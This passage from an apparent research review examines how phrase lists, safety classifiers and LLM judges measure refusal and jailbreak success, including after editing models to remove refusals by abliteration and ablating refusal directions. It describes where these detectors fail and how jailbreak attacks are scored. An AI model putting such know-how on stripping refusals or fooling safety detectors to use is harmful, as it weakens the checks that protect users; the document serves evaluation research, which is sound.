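| Labeller | Precision | Recall | Share labelled harmful |
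|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier found nearly all the harmful responses but flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. The LLM judges missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful responses. Recall this low makes a judge less useful for ranking, even if its precision is high. Qwen2.5 7B would need seven or eight times as many prompts as the classifier to separate two components equally well, even if its errors were constant.

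This is weak evidence against strong judges, because the largest LLM judge had only 7 billion parameters and Gao did not tune the prompt. A better prompt might have recovered much of the missing recall. It is stronger evidence that replacing a phrase list with a language model is not enough to make a detector reliable.

The judges behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* also made many errors on jailbroken responses, which often contain codes, stories or unusual formats. The combined judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. MLCommons considers them unsuitable for exact rates but stable enough for relative grades, because comparison with a fixed reference system should cancel out errors that all systems share, though not errors that differ between systems.

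### Samples on which judges matched human readers

The HarmBench classifier was right on 90.1% of responses in Gao's sample and 88.3% of the 400 responses on which Mu compared evaluators, but Schwinn and colleagues found that it performed close to chance. The classifier was the same, so the difference must come from the responses, how the researchers chose them, or the human definition of harm.

Automated judges agree more closely with people when many of the responses are easy refusals. Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 responses to jailbreaks and took the median of five people's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT rubric, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, was off by an average of 0.077, the HarmBench classifier by 0.090, and string matching by 0.580. The first two errors are small, but the published averages imply that people rated about three-quarters of the responses zero.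 On the rest, the rubric's average error rose to 0.196.

Mu's second dataset excludes refusals, and only 73 of its 330 responses are successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's prompt classified 85.5% of the 330 responses correctly, but labelling every response a failure would have been correct for 78%. Only 64.7% of the responses that the prompt flagged as successful jailbreaks actually were.

Studies of refusal itself report better agreement on difficult responses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) oversampled responses that judges were likely to mislabel, such as long refusals and those with no refusal keywords. Two judges gave the same label to 89 of the 100 responses, and their shared label matched one author's on 81 of those 89. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the response a refusal and the author labelled it compliance.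 This comparison excludes the 11 responses on which the judges differed, which were presumably even harder.

This, together with the results for GPT-4o in Xie et al. and GPT-4 in Rao et al., makes a reasonable case for using a strong judge as the reference for refusal. The case is weaker for harm, because people agree less about harm and judges have failed badly on some samples.

Only one of these tests involved interventions, and its results are encouraging, though it was small. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to decide whether altered models had complied with harmful requests, then checked it against two human raters. The classifier matched their consensus on 92 of 97 responses (kappa = 0.90), and all five errors were safe responses labelled as compliance. But the errors were not spread evenly. For one random control, an edit included only for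 comparison, Llama Guard 3's compliance rate was 32.3%, far higher than the human raters' rate.

Human labels are not perfect references either. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a blind review of 84 responses on which an automated evaluator had disagreed with a person. The reviewers overturned 18 of the human labels, so some of a judge's apparent errors are human errors. Because they reviewed only disagreements, their corrections could only increase the measured agreement, and any mistakes that the person and the evaluator shared stayed in the data. Rao and colleagues also used disagreements with GPT-4 to find doubtful labels in their main test set, which may have raised GPT-4's score slightly.

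Using a newer model as the judge doesn't guarantee better accuracy. *CompOrca* (2026) used a language model to search a large collection of training data for responses that fail to comply, counting statements of inability as well as refusals. On 450 responses labelled by one author, two models from 2026 differed widely: LongCat-2.0 matched the author's labels on 83.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 50.7%.

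No published test appears to have compared refusal labels from the frontier models of late 2026 with human labels. The evidence for strong judges of refusal comes mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Today's models surpassed these long ago and are probably better at judging refusals, but how much better is unknown. The hard cases have also changed, now that models often give the safe part of an answer and withhold the rest.

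### Judges that make the same mistakes

Researchers without human labels sometimes check one judge against another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show why agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses, and compared the answers with the datasets' labels.

On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote was right 68% of the time there, less often than the average single judge.

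Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three frontier judges on the safety dataset, the result is about 1.4. Ten weaker open models with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

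Correlated errors can make two judges agree more often without making either more accurate. For example, two judges that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no labels would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent, and on 92% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the datasets, since a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the weaker judges. But for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few bad labels could account for a large share of the apparent errors. The study also measured preferences rather than refusals, so its exact correlations may not carry over.

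*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between LLM judges and a different kind of judge, two decision models from separate vendors. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges were almost unanimous but wrong. When three of the judges mislabelled a response, the fourth's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

Shared errors are a particular concern when a small classifier learned from a stronger judge. The HarmBench classifier learned from GPT-4's labels, and the fine-tuned StrongREJECT evaluator learned from the rubric version's scores. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter WildGuard's training data. If one of these classifiers agrees with a related judge about which components matter, the agreement may partly reflect mistakes they share.

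A phrase list has no such training, but some LLM judges make the same mistake as a phrase list. Gao put a refusing sentence in front of responses that each judge had correctly labelled harmful, leaving the harmful text unchanged. Phi-3.5-mini changed its verdict on 39% of the responses it had labelled correctly, Qwen2.5 7B on 83%, and the HarmBench classifier on only 0.4%. If an intervention makes a model decline and then answer anyway, a phrase list and a weak judge could therefore agree on the wrong ranking.

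### Noise, and judges that decline to grade

A judge may also give different labels to the same response. Larsen's study included identical responses because the same model had answered the same prompt several times. Claude Haiku, at its default temperature, gave different labels to 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. Both rates are small, but Qwen's is about eight times Llama's, so a repeat test on the unedited model may underestimate the noise after an intervention.

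A safety-trained judge may refuse to process the harmful text it has to grade. Mu chose an uncensored judge model for this reason. Schwinn and colleagues report that companies often suspended their accounts for sending harmful requests for judgment, which is one reason they left out proprietary models. Safety-trained and proprietary judges may therefore be least available for harmful responses, which are the most important ones to grade.

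The effect of missing grades depends on how the researcher records them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ablating A, B and C leaves true refusal rates of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, and that all other responses are harmful answers. If the judge declines to grade 30% of the harmful answers in each case and the researcher drops them, the measured refusal rates are 0.38, 0.59 and 0.85. All three are too high, but the order is right. If the judge instead declines to grade 60% of the harmful answers after A is ablated and none after B is ablated, the measured rate for A becomes 0.52 and the rate for B stays at 0.50. B then looks more important than A, because many of the answers given after ablating A were too harmful for the judge to grade.

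An automatic parser can mistake a judge's refusal to grade for a grade. Larsen's program looked for whichever of the words "refuse", "partial" and "comply" came first in each judge's reply, ignoring capitals. If a judge answered "I must refuse to evaluate this", the program would record that the tested model had refused. Only 35 of 35,040 paired gradings lacked a usable label, but that count would exclude any declined grading that contained one of the three words. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recording gradings that the provider marks as declined separately from replies that their program cannot read.

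## Whether rankings of models and attacks survive a change of detector

A few studies scored the same models, attacks or steering methods in more than one way, so the resulting rankings can be compared directly. None of them ranked components, but they help show when a ranking survives a change of detector.

### Seventy-nine models and two judges

The largest comparison is by Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They sent 2,622 prompts, about nine-tenths of them harmful, to models from 24 providers. Their keyword judge counted a response as a successful attack if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases and was at least ten characters long. Their second judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified responses by whether they gave substantive help with the request. To save money, they used it on only 493 of the prompts for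 79 models, a total of 38,947 responses.

The average attack success rate (ASR) was 51.3% according to the keyword judge and 22.6% according to GPT-4o-mini. The two rates for a single model differed by 28.8 points on average, almost exactly the gap between the two averages, so the keyword judge must have given the higher rate for nearly every model. The two judges still ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87.

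By the earlier formula, a correlation of 0.87 over 79 models means a model's two ranks typically differed by about 12 places. If the success rates roughly followed a bell curve, the judges would have ordered about one in six pairs of models differently and shared about seven of their top ten models. This agreement is good enough to separate robust models from vulnerable ones, but not to identify the most vulnerable.

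The models were also easy to rank because their attack success rates differed so much. By the keyword count, no attack succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.6% succeeded on GLM-5 and 12.5% on Claude 3 Haiku, compared with the average of about 51%. GLM-5 and an average model would switch places only if the judges' errors differed enough between the two models to close a gap of nearly 50 points. Sampling noise was small too, at most 2.3 points for a rate measured on 493 prompts.

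Some of the agreement was automatic, because both judges counted a response as a refusal without reading it if the provider had blocked the request or the response was empty. The provider blocked most requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model's place near the bottom of both rankings is little evidence of how well either judge classifies the responses it reads.

With so much spread and so little noise, constant errors would have produced a correlation close to 1. The lower figure of 0.87 suggests that the judges' errors varied from model to model or that the two judges measured different things, and both are likely. A polite evasion counts as a successful attack under the keyword rule but not under GPT-4o-mini's question about help. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak reference, since Li and colleagues found that it overcounts refusals by an amount that varies widely between models. The keyword judge's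 correlation with a strong judge could therefore be higher or lower than 0.87.

### Close contests in the same study

Helm and colleagues also compared options that were much closer together. They defended models by putting an example of a harmful request and a refusal before each prompt. For each of 23 models, they chose the most effective of 220 examples, then tried those examples on other models. They tested whether to take a new model's example from a random model, a model by the same provider, or the model whose responses were most similar to its own.

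Borrowing from the most similar model worked best under both judges, but its lead was smaller under GPT-4o-mini. On 30 models, it lowered the ASR by 32.7 points under the keyword judge, 4.1 more than borrowing from the same provider (28.6). Under GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the ASR by 22.1 points, only 0.9 more than borrowing from the same provider (21.2).

The best way to measure similarity between models depended on the judge. Helm and colleagues used cross-validation to choose between the full distances between the models' responses and maps that reduced those distances to between 1 and 16 dimensions. They repeated the choice 51 times, leaving out a different model each time. The two-dimensional map was selected all 51 times under the keyword judge, while the full distances were selected 50 times under GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the advantage of borrowing from the most similar model over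 borrowing from a random one, in percentage points of ASR.

| How similarity was measured | Keyword judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 dimensions | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 dimensions | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 dimensions | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 8 dimensions | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 16 dimensions | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Full distances | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is about 0.5. It is about 0.8 for the advantage over borrowing from the same provider, and seven options are too few to say which figure is more typical. Every advantage in the table is positive, so similarity helps whichever judge is used. The best measure of similarity depends on the judge, but under GPT-4o-mini the top two options are only a tenth of a point apart.

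An effect near zero can also change sign with the detector. For 11 of the models, Helm and colleagues subtracted the extra refusals of harmless prompts from the reduction in successful attacks. The net benefit was +2 points with the keyword judge and −2 with GPT-4o-mini.

A sweep over components resembles these close contests more than it resembles the ranking of 79 models, since most components differ little in their effect on refusal. The selection of examples is even more similar to a sweep, because it meant picking one of 220 candidates. GPT-4o-mini rescored the defences only after they had been chosen and transferred, so it is unclear whether it would have picked the same ones.

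### When the quantity changes and the detector does not

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that refusal rate misranks models. They gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in sets of three. Each set poses the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more hazardous organism (the borderline tier), and a protein from a highly dangerous pathogen or a toxin (the dual-use tier). Three LLM judges labelled five responses to each prompt. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

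The rankings in this study differ because Weidener and colleagues changed the measure they ranked by, while the judges and most of the responses stayed the same. Their alternative to the refusal rate is Youden's *J*, which described a detector in the formulas above. Here it describes a model, and equals the share of dual-use prompts the model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. Kimi refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts and 91.5% of benign ones, so it fell from first place by refusal rate to 13th by *J*. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones, and rose from seventh to first.

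The four correlations below compare rankings of the 19 models. Weidener and colleagues report the first, and the other three can be calculated from their tables.

| First ranking | Second ranking | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, all prompts | The same, also counting partial answers as refusals | 0.997 |
| Refusal rate, dual-use prompts | The same, also counting partial answers as refusals | 0.91 |
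| Refusal rate, all prompts | *J*, dual-use against benign | 0.78 |
| *J*, dual-use against benign | *J*, openly harmful against benign | 0.64 |

A single model can greatly affect such figures. Without Kimi, the correlation between refusal rate and *J* rises from 0.78 to 0.91. Counting partial answers as refusals mainly affects models that hedge. DeepSeek R1 never refused a dual-use prompt but answered 36% of them only in part, so this change moves it from last place to 11th.

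The last row replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 requests that openly ask for something harmful. GPT-5.4 Mini drops from 5th to 16th because it refused only 10.7% of them, compared with 42.1% of the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues used a phrase-based classifier instead of the judges for this row, so the detector changed along with the prompts.

The classifier probably contributed little to the change in order. It agreed with the judges on 97.3% of a sample of 150 prompts from the main benchmark (kappa 0.94), and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that it missed. Many of the refusals were stereotyped, which made them easy to detect by phrase matching. The judges labelled 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's four models with the same reason, a reference to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use a few standard templates.

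*RefusalBench* is therefore weak evidence against cheap detectors, despite its conclusion about refusal rates. It does show that the choice of what to measure can matter more than the choice of detector. Suppose that ablating one component cuts refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by 40 points each, while ablating another cuts refusals of harmful prompts by 30 points and doesn't change refusals of harmless ones. The first component ranks higher if the sweep measures refusals of harmful prompts, but the second ranks higher if it measures the change in *J*, even with a perfect detector.

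### Attacks are harder to rank than models

An attack often determines the form of the response as well as whether the model complies, so a detector's accuracy can vary a lot between attacks. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested this with Garak, an open-source tool that scans models for weaknesses. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, which produced about 23,000 responses. They labelled each response twice, once with Garak's default detectors, mostly fixed rules such as keyword matching, and once with Grok-4.1 as an LLM judge.

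The two labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading. Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as a reference for the 22 categories, after finding that it matched a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses. Garak's detectors were right on 72% of responses on average, ranging from 2% to 100% by category. Grok-4.1 averaged 89%, though Garak's detectors did better in four categories.

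The study reports how success rates change with the detector but does not report a rank correlation. Even so, Garak's 2% accuracy on Misleading attacks almost guarantees some reversals in rank. A detector that gives the wrong yes-or-no label 98% of the time reports a success rate within two points of 100% minus the reference rate. If GPT-5.2 found that Misleading attacks succeeded 10% of the time, for example, Garak would report between 88% and 92%. The attack would then wrongly rank above every accurately measured attack with a success rate between about 10% and 90%. The three models would also tend to rank in reverse order on that attack, unless their true rates were within a few points of each other.

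Erez and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty in a success rate depends mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the model. If so, ranking models on one attack is safer than ranking attacks on one model, as long as the detector does better than chance on that attack. The evidence is limited because they seem to have calculated one agreement rate per attack and applied it to all three models, which would make the uncertainty look the same for every model.

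Much of the variation between categories arises because Garak uses different detectors for different attacks, so a ranking of its success rates compares results that were measured differently. Several categories also have little to do with refusal, such as one that tests whether a model invents software packages. A component sweep normally avoids this variation by applying one detector to the same prompts throughout.

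In *JailbreakEval* (2024), Ran, Liu and colleagues reviewed about 90 papers on jailbreaks and found that string matching was the second most common way to measure success. They objected to treating one classifier as a fair standard for all attacks, because it might favour some of them. In the same year, Souly and colleagues found that string matching had a large average error. The error is large enough to change the order of jailbreaks, but it measures only how far off the scores were, so it cannot show whether the order was wrong.

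Ran and colleagues tested 20 evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses, and their results show how much the performance of the same phrase list can vary. The table compares a list from an influential 2023 paper on jailbreaks with an LLM judge using an OpenAI chat model. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, and *J* is the share found minus the share wrongly flagged.

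| Evaluator | Test set | Successful attacks found | Failed attacks wrongly flagged | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | JAILJUDGE | 94% | 38% | 0.56 |
| Phrase list | Safe-RLHF | 99% | 96% | 0.03 |
| LLM judge | JAILJUDGE | 75% | 3% | 0.72 |
| LLM judge | Safe-RLHF | 69% | 7% | 0.62 |

The phrase list is almost useless on Safe-RLHF, where it labelled nearly every response a successful attack because hardly any, harmful or not, contained a refusal phrase. A similar problem arises with edited models that no longer refuse. The list can show that the refusals have gone, but it cannot rank several such edits by how often the answers are harmful.

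### Steering methods with three judges

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, compared how judges scored methods for steering a model towards a concept, such as anger or scientific vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each rated how well the text expressed the concept and how well it was written. One judge was consistently more lenient and another stricter, but Jafari and colleagues report that the order of the methods was stable across judges on both tasks they tested.

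Agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 across all seven methods. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For individual methods, it ranged from 0.83 for LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, to 0.33 for DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Six of the seven were below 0.81. The pooled figure is probably higher because the methods differ widely in how well they work, and the judges agree about those broad differences even when they disagree about individual responses. Pooling very different models would raise agreement in the same way.

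The lenient judge gave especially generous scores to DPO and to steering by prompt. This is differential error, so the ranking survived only because the gaps between methods were larger than the differences in leniency, or because the errors happened to leave the order unchanged. Jafari and colleagues report no rank correlation for the methods, so it is hard to tell how narrowly the ranking survived. All three judges are small models, and expressing a concept is a matter of degree, unlike most refusals. The result supports the idea that a ranking can survive uneven leniency, but it is little guide to how much unevenness a ranking of refusal components could tolerate.

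### From models to components

The correlation of 0.87 between the keyword judge and GPT-4o-mini would probably be lower for components, because their true effects are closer together. In a simple model, one judge's rate is the other's rate, rescaled, plus an error that varies from item to item. Under this model, the ordinary correlation of 0.86 between the 79 pairs of rates implies that the error's standard deviation was about 0.58 times that of the rates. If the error stays the same size while the rates move closer together, the expected correlation falls quickly.

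| Spread of the rates, relative to the 79 models | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.86 |
| One half | 0.65 |
| One quarter | 0.39 |
| One tenth | 0.17 |

These figures may be too pessimistic, because models from 24 providers learned to refuse in many different styles, whereas edited versions of one model start from the same style. If the error shrank in proportion to the spread, the correlation would stay at 0.86. The result for components depends on the ratio of error to spread, which cannot be determined from studies of separate models.

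The ratio probably also varies along the ranking. For most heads, ablation barely changes the responses, so the detector's errors stay nearly constant, but there is almost no true difference to measure. The top components have larger effects and are easier to separate, but removing them is more likely to change how the model writes.

A second experiment by Helm and colleagues is closer to a component sweep because it varies a single model. They ran Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, even though the weights stayed the same. Comparing two judges' rankings of these variants would show how well the judges agree when the underlying model is fixed, but GPT-4o-mini's scores cover only the separate models.

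Provider blocks, which both detectors automatically count as refusals, also raise the detectors' agreement on models. They don't occur in a component sweep, because researchers run the edited model on their own computers. Stock templates help a phrase list only while the model uses them, and an intervention may change the model's wording. For both reasons, the correlation across models is more likely to overstate than to understate the detectors' agreement on components.

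## How editing a model changes its detectors' errors

Editing a model changes the text that a detector labels. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran detectors on edited models, and in each study the detectors' errors changed with the edit.

### Phrase matching before and after an edit

The largest comparison is in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, for which Young edited ten open chat models to remove their refusals. The models form five pairs of an older and a newer release. Young applied four or five editing methods to each model and ran the resulting 42 edited models on 972 harmful prompts, with up to 512 tokens per response. Young labelled each response twice, once with a list of 33 phrases and once with the safety classifier WildGuard.

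Kappa between the phrase list and WildGuard was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. Kappa depends on how common refusals are, and the edits cut the refusal rate measured by WildGuard from 80% to 32%. If the phrase list's error rates had stayed the same, this drop would have lowered kappa to about 0.60. The rest of the fall comes from changes in those error rates.

We can calculate those error rates from Young's counts of disagreements, using WildGuard as the reference. The table lists the rates as *s* (refusals caught) and *f* (false alarms), counting a match anywhere in the response.

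| Models | Refusal rate, WildGuard | Refusal rate, phrase list | *s* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 originals | 80.2% | 82.8% | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 32 edited versions of the eight larger models | 32.3% | 42.0% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 10 edited versions of the two smaller models | 29.1% | 33.3% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 4 larger models with a modified version of one edit | 29.9% | 47.0% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 8 edited models that other people had published | 6.4% | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.20 |

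The list missed 4% of refusals before the edits and between 28% and 42% afterwards. The false-alarm rate changed less on average, but it applied to many more responses because the edited models refused less often. Across the 42 edited models, false alarms added 18 percentage points to the measured refusal rate and missed refusals subtracted 10.

The errors also differ between groups of edited models. WildGuard's refusal rates for the smaller models (29.1%) and the four models with the modified edit (29.9%) were almost the same, but the phrase list's rates for the two groups differed by 14 points. The groups contain different models, so the table can't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the model. Either way, a researcher could not have used the list's errors on the original models to correct its counts for the edited ones.

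The way Young chose the edits may explain some of the missed refusals. For each method and model, an automated search tried 100 versions of the edit on a separate set of 100 prompts. It kept the version with the fewest phrase matches among those that barely changed the model's first-token predictions on harmless prompts. This kind of search favours edits that stop the model from using the listed phrases, whether or not it still refuses. Picking the component with the lowest phrase count from a sweep creates the same bias, so the detector's errors are likely to be worse for that component than for a typical one.

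### Long answers and late disclaimers

The comparison also depends on how much of each response the list searches. When it searched the full response, it counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard across the 42 edited models. When it searched only the first 100 tokens, as in the automated search, the difference was 0.5 points.

That small average is the result of two large errors that happened to cancel. About half the responses ended naturally and the other half ran into the 512-token limit:

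| Responses from edited models | WildGuard | Phrases in first 100 tokens | Phrases in full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended before the limit | 52.4% | 42.1% | 51.2% |
| Cut off at the limit | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.1% |

Most of the responses that reached the limit are long answers, and more than a fifth of them contain a listed phrase in the first 100 tokens. More listed phrases appear later, which Young attributes to safety remarks and disclaimers near the end of answers that WildGuard labels as compliance. Among the shorter responses, the 100-token window misses refusals whose first listed phrase comes later.

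An intervention that changes answer length can therefore change the phrase count without changing the refusal rate. If the gaps within each row stay the same, the phrase list's estimate at 100 tokens would be 4.0 points too low for an edited model with 30% of its responses cut off, and 4.6 points too high for one with 70% cut off. Two interventions with the same judged refusal rate would then appear almost nine points apart.

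The direction of the error is hard to predict. Young expected phrase matching to undercount refusals on edited models, but on average it did not do so at any window. Yet Young also mentions a developer's informal comparison in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and an LLM judge found more than 33.

Like a phrase list, an LLM judge can mistake an answer with disclaimers for a refusal. Young cites a hand check by Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), who found that an LLM judge counted too many refusals among such answers.

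### What the gaps do to a ranking

At 100 tokens, the phrase count and WildGuard's count differed by an average of 7.0 points per edited model. The phrase count was higher for 24 models and lower for 18. The difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 42 models after correction for multiple tests.

Gaps of this size would not change a ranking of all 42 models much, because the models' refusal rates differ so widely. The rates WildGuard measures range from 0.6% to 90.1%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the refusal rate, their standard deviation is about 9 points, and the expected correlation between the two detectors' rates is about 0.94. This estimate is based on averages, but both detectors classified the same responses.

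Detector errors matter more near the top of the ranking. For four of the ten original models, the two edits that left the fewest judged refusals were within 2.2 points of each other. A detector with a typical error of seven points is unlikely to order such pairs reliably.

Young reports a Spearman correlation of 0.77 between the phrase counts from the search and WildGuard's rates for the 42 selected models, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.87. This correlation doesn't only reflect how differently the two detectors rank models, because the measurements differ in several other ways. The phrase counts come from 100 prompts, so each has a sampling error of up to five points. WildGuard's rates come from 972 other prompts, a fifth of which ask for malicious code. The search had also minimised the phrase counts, so some of the selected versions had low counts partly by luck. These differences probably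 lower the correlation, and phrase matching itself may be responsible for only a small part of the gap between 0.77 and 1.

The same mixture affects which editing method comes out best. In 12 comparisons of editing methods on a single model, the method with the lowest phrase count in the search also left the fewest judged refusals 7 times, compared with about three expected from random choice. Some of the five failures may be near ties, since the best two edits were often close. Chance in the search also affected the results. When Young repeated the search for the two smaller models with a different random seed, WildGuard's refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points. An ordinary ablation sweep does not have this source of noise, because ablating the same head twice gives the same model.

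One of Young's findings would have changed with a different measurement. For one editing method, the phrase counts and WildGuard's rates gave opposite results for whether the older or the newer model kept more refusals in three of the four larger pairs. The prompts changed along with the detector, so it is unclear which caused the reversals.

WildGuard is not a strong judge, and nobody had checked its labels for these edited models against human labels. It agreed well with a second safety classifier, Qwen3Guard (kappa 0.82), but that agreement could partly reflect shared mistakes. Young reasonably treats the results as disagreement between two fallible detectors. The results are good evidence that at least one detector's errors changed after the edits, but weaker evidence that the phrase list was at fault.

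### Degenerate output

In Young's study, at most 0.6% of responses from any of the 42 models were degenerate, probably because the search rejected edits that changed the first-token predictions too much. Component sweeps often don't reject such edits.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, studied a case where degenerate output was common. They ablated a refusal direction in eight models, but only after the last layer, where the effect on the next token has an exact formula. With *x* as the residual stream's state and *r* as the direction,

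new token scores = *k* × (old token scores − √*d* · cos(*x*, *r*) · *w*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in *x*, and *w* is a fixed list with one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary. The factor *k* is positive, so it does not affect which token scores highest. Because *w* is fixed, the ablation raises or lowers the scores of the same tokens at every step, by an amount that depends on how closely the state aligns with the direction.

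If the adjustment is larger than the spread of the original scores, the same few tokens always score highest and the text becomes repetitive. The adjustment was that large in only one of the eight models, Gemma-2-9B, which produced text like "Here's the truth: Here Here Here" on half of 240 harmful prompts. Dang and Ngo detected such text with a compression program. They called a response of at least 200 bytes degenerate if it shrank to less than a fifth of its length. Ordinary prose shrinks to about half.

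The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of 120 degenerate responses harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.3% of them harmful. The two safety classifiers agreed on the 120 fluent responses from the same model.

This disagreement greatly affected the comparison between ordinary ablation and a corrected version that rarely produces degenerate text. The table gives the share of Gemma-2-9B's responses labelled harmful, averaged over six repeats that each used different prompts to compute the direction. In the last column, degenerate responses count as harmless.

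| Intervention | Degenerate | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ablation | 50% | 14.7% | 64.8% | 15.8% |
| Corrected ablation | 1% | 14.0% | 18.4% | 17.3% |

According to the unfiltered Llama Guard labels, ordinary ablation was 46 points more effective, and the difference was significant in all six repeats. With the filter, it was 1.5 points less effective, which is within the noise. More repeats would not have exposed the error, because it was the same every time.

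Degenerate output from one model also affected the ranking of all eight. When the models are ranked by their share of harmful responses after ordinary ablation, the two classifiers' rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.69. Counting degenerate responses as harmless raises it to 0.95. Most of the change comes from Gemma-2-9B, which drops from second to sixth in Llama Guard's ranking.

The effect on a component ranking depends on how the researcher turns these labels into refusals. If every response labelled harmless counts as a refusal, the HarmBench classifier would give 118 refusals among the 120 degenerate responses, and Llama Guard would give two. A phrase list would usually give none, since repeated nonsense seldom contains a refusal phrase. Suppose a sweep ablates a component that the model needs in order to write at all, such as an early-layer MLP. That component could land at the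 top of a ranking based on phrases or Llama Guard, and near the bottom of one based on the HarmBench classifier, although it has no special role in refusal.

A study that uses a fluency filter must decide whether degenerate responses stay in the denominator. Dang and Ngo keep them and count them as failed attacks. If they had dropped them, the attack success rate under Llama Guard would have been about 31% for ordinary ablation and 17% for the corrected version, a large difference in favour of ordinary ablation. Neither rule shows what the model would have done on the prompts where its text degenerated. The compression test detects only repetition, so varied but meaningless text would pass.

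Counting degenerate responses as failed attacks causes a different problem when the intervention is meant to strengthen refusal, because a broken model can look like a perfect defence. Dang and Ngo tested such an intervention by amplifying the direction in Gemma-2-9B and presenting harmful requests inside jailbreaks. At one strength, 95% of the model's responses were degenerate and the filtered success rate was zero with both classifiers.

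Multiple-choice tests are a poor safeguard against this. Gemma-2-9B scored 69.8% on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, before ordinary ablation and 69.4% after it. The test compares only the model's scores for four answer letters, so a model can do well on it and still be unable to finish a paragraph. Arditi and colleagues relied partly on such tests to check that their edited models were still coherent.

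The classifiers sometimes disagreed about fluent text as well. For Gemma-2-2B with the filter on, the corrected ablation was 11.2 points less effective than the ordinary one when scored by Llama Guard, again in all six repeats. When scored by the HarmBench classifier, the difference was 2.6 points and was not significant in any repeat. At most about 1% of these responses were degenerate, so repetition can't explain the disagreement.

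### Evasive replies after the refusing opening has gone

The corrected ablation kept Gemma-2-9B fluent but did not make it comply. The model stopped opening with a refusal, but it deflected in 116 of 240 responses, with openings such as "Here's the thing: X is harmful". The HarmBench classifier labelled only about 14% of the responses harmful.

A first-token score would count these deflections as successes for the intervention. String matching with stock phrases such as "I cannot" would miss many of them, while the list Akram and colleagues used would match those containing the word "harmful". For this intervention, two reasonable phrase lists could classify almost half of the responses differently.

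Dang and Ngo also tried to remove the deflections. They found a direction that separated deflecting responses from complying ones, but ablating it alone left the rate of harmful responses at its original level, and ablating both directions together barely helped. Deflection in this model therefore seems to depend on something other than the component that controls the opening. A detector that reads only the opening cannot pick up that second mechanism.

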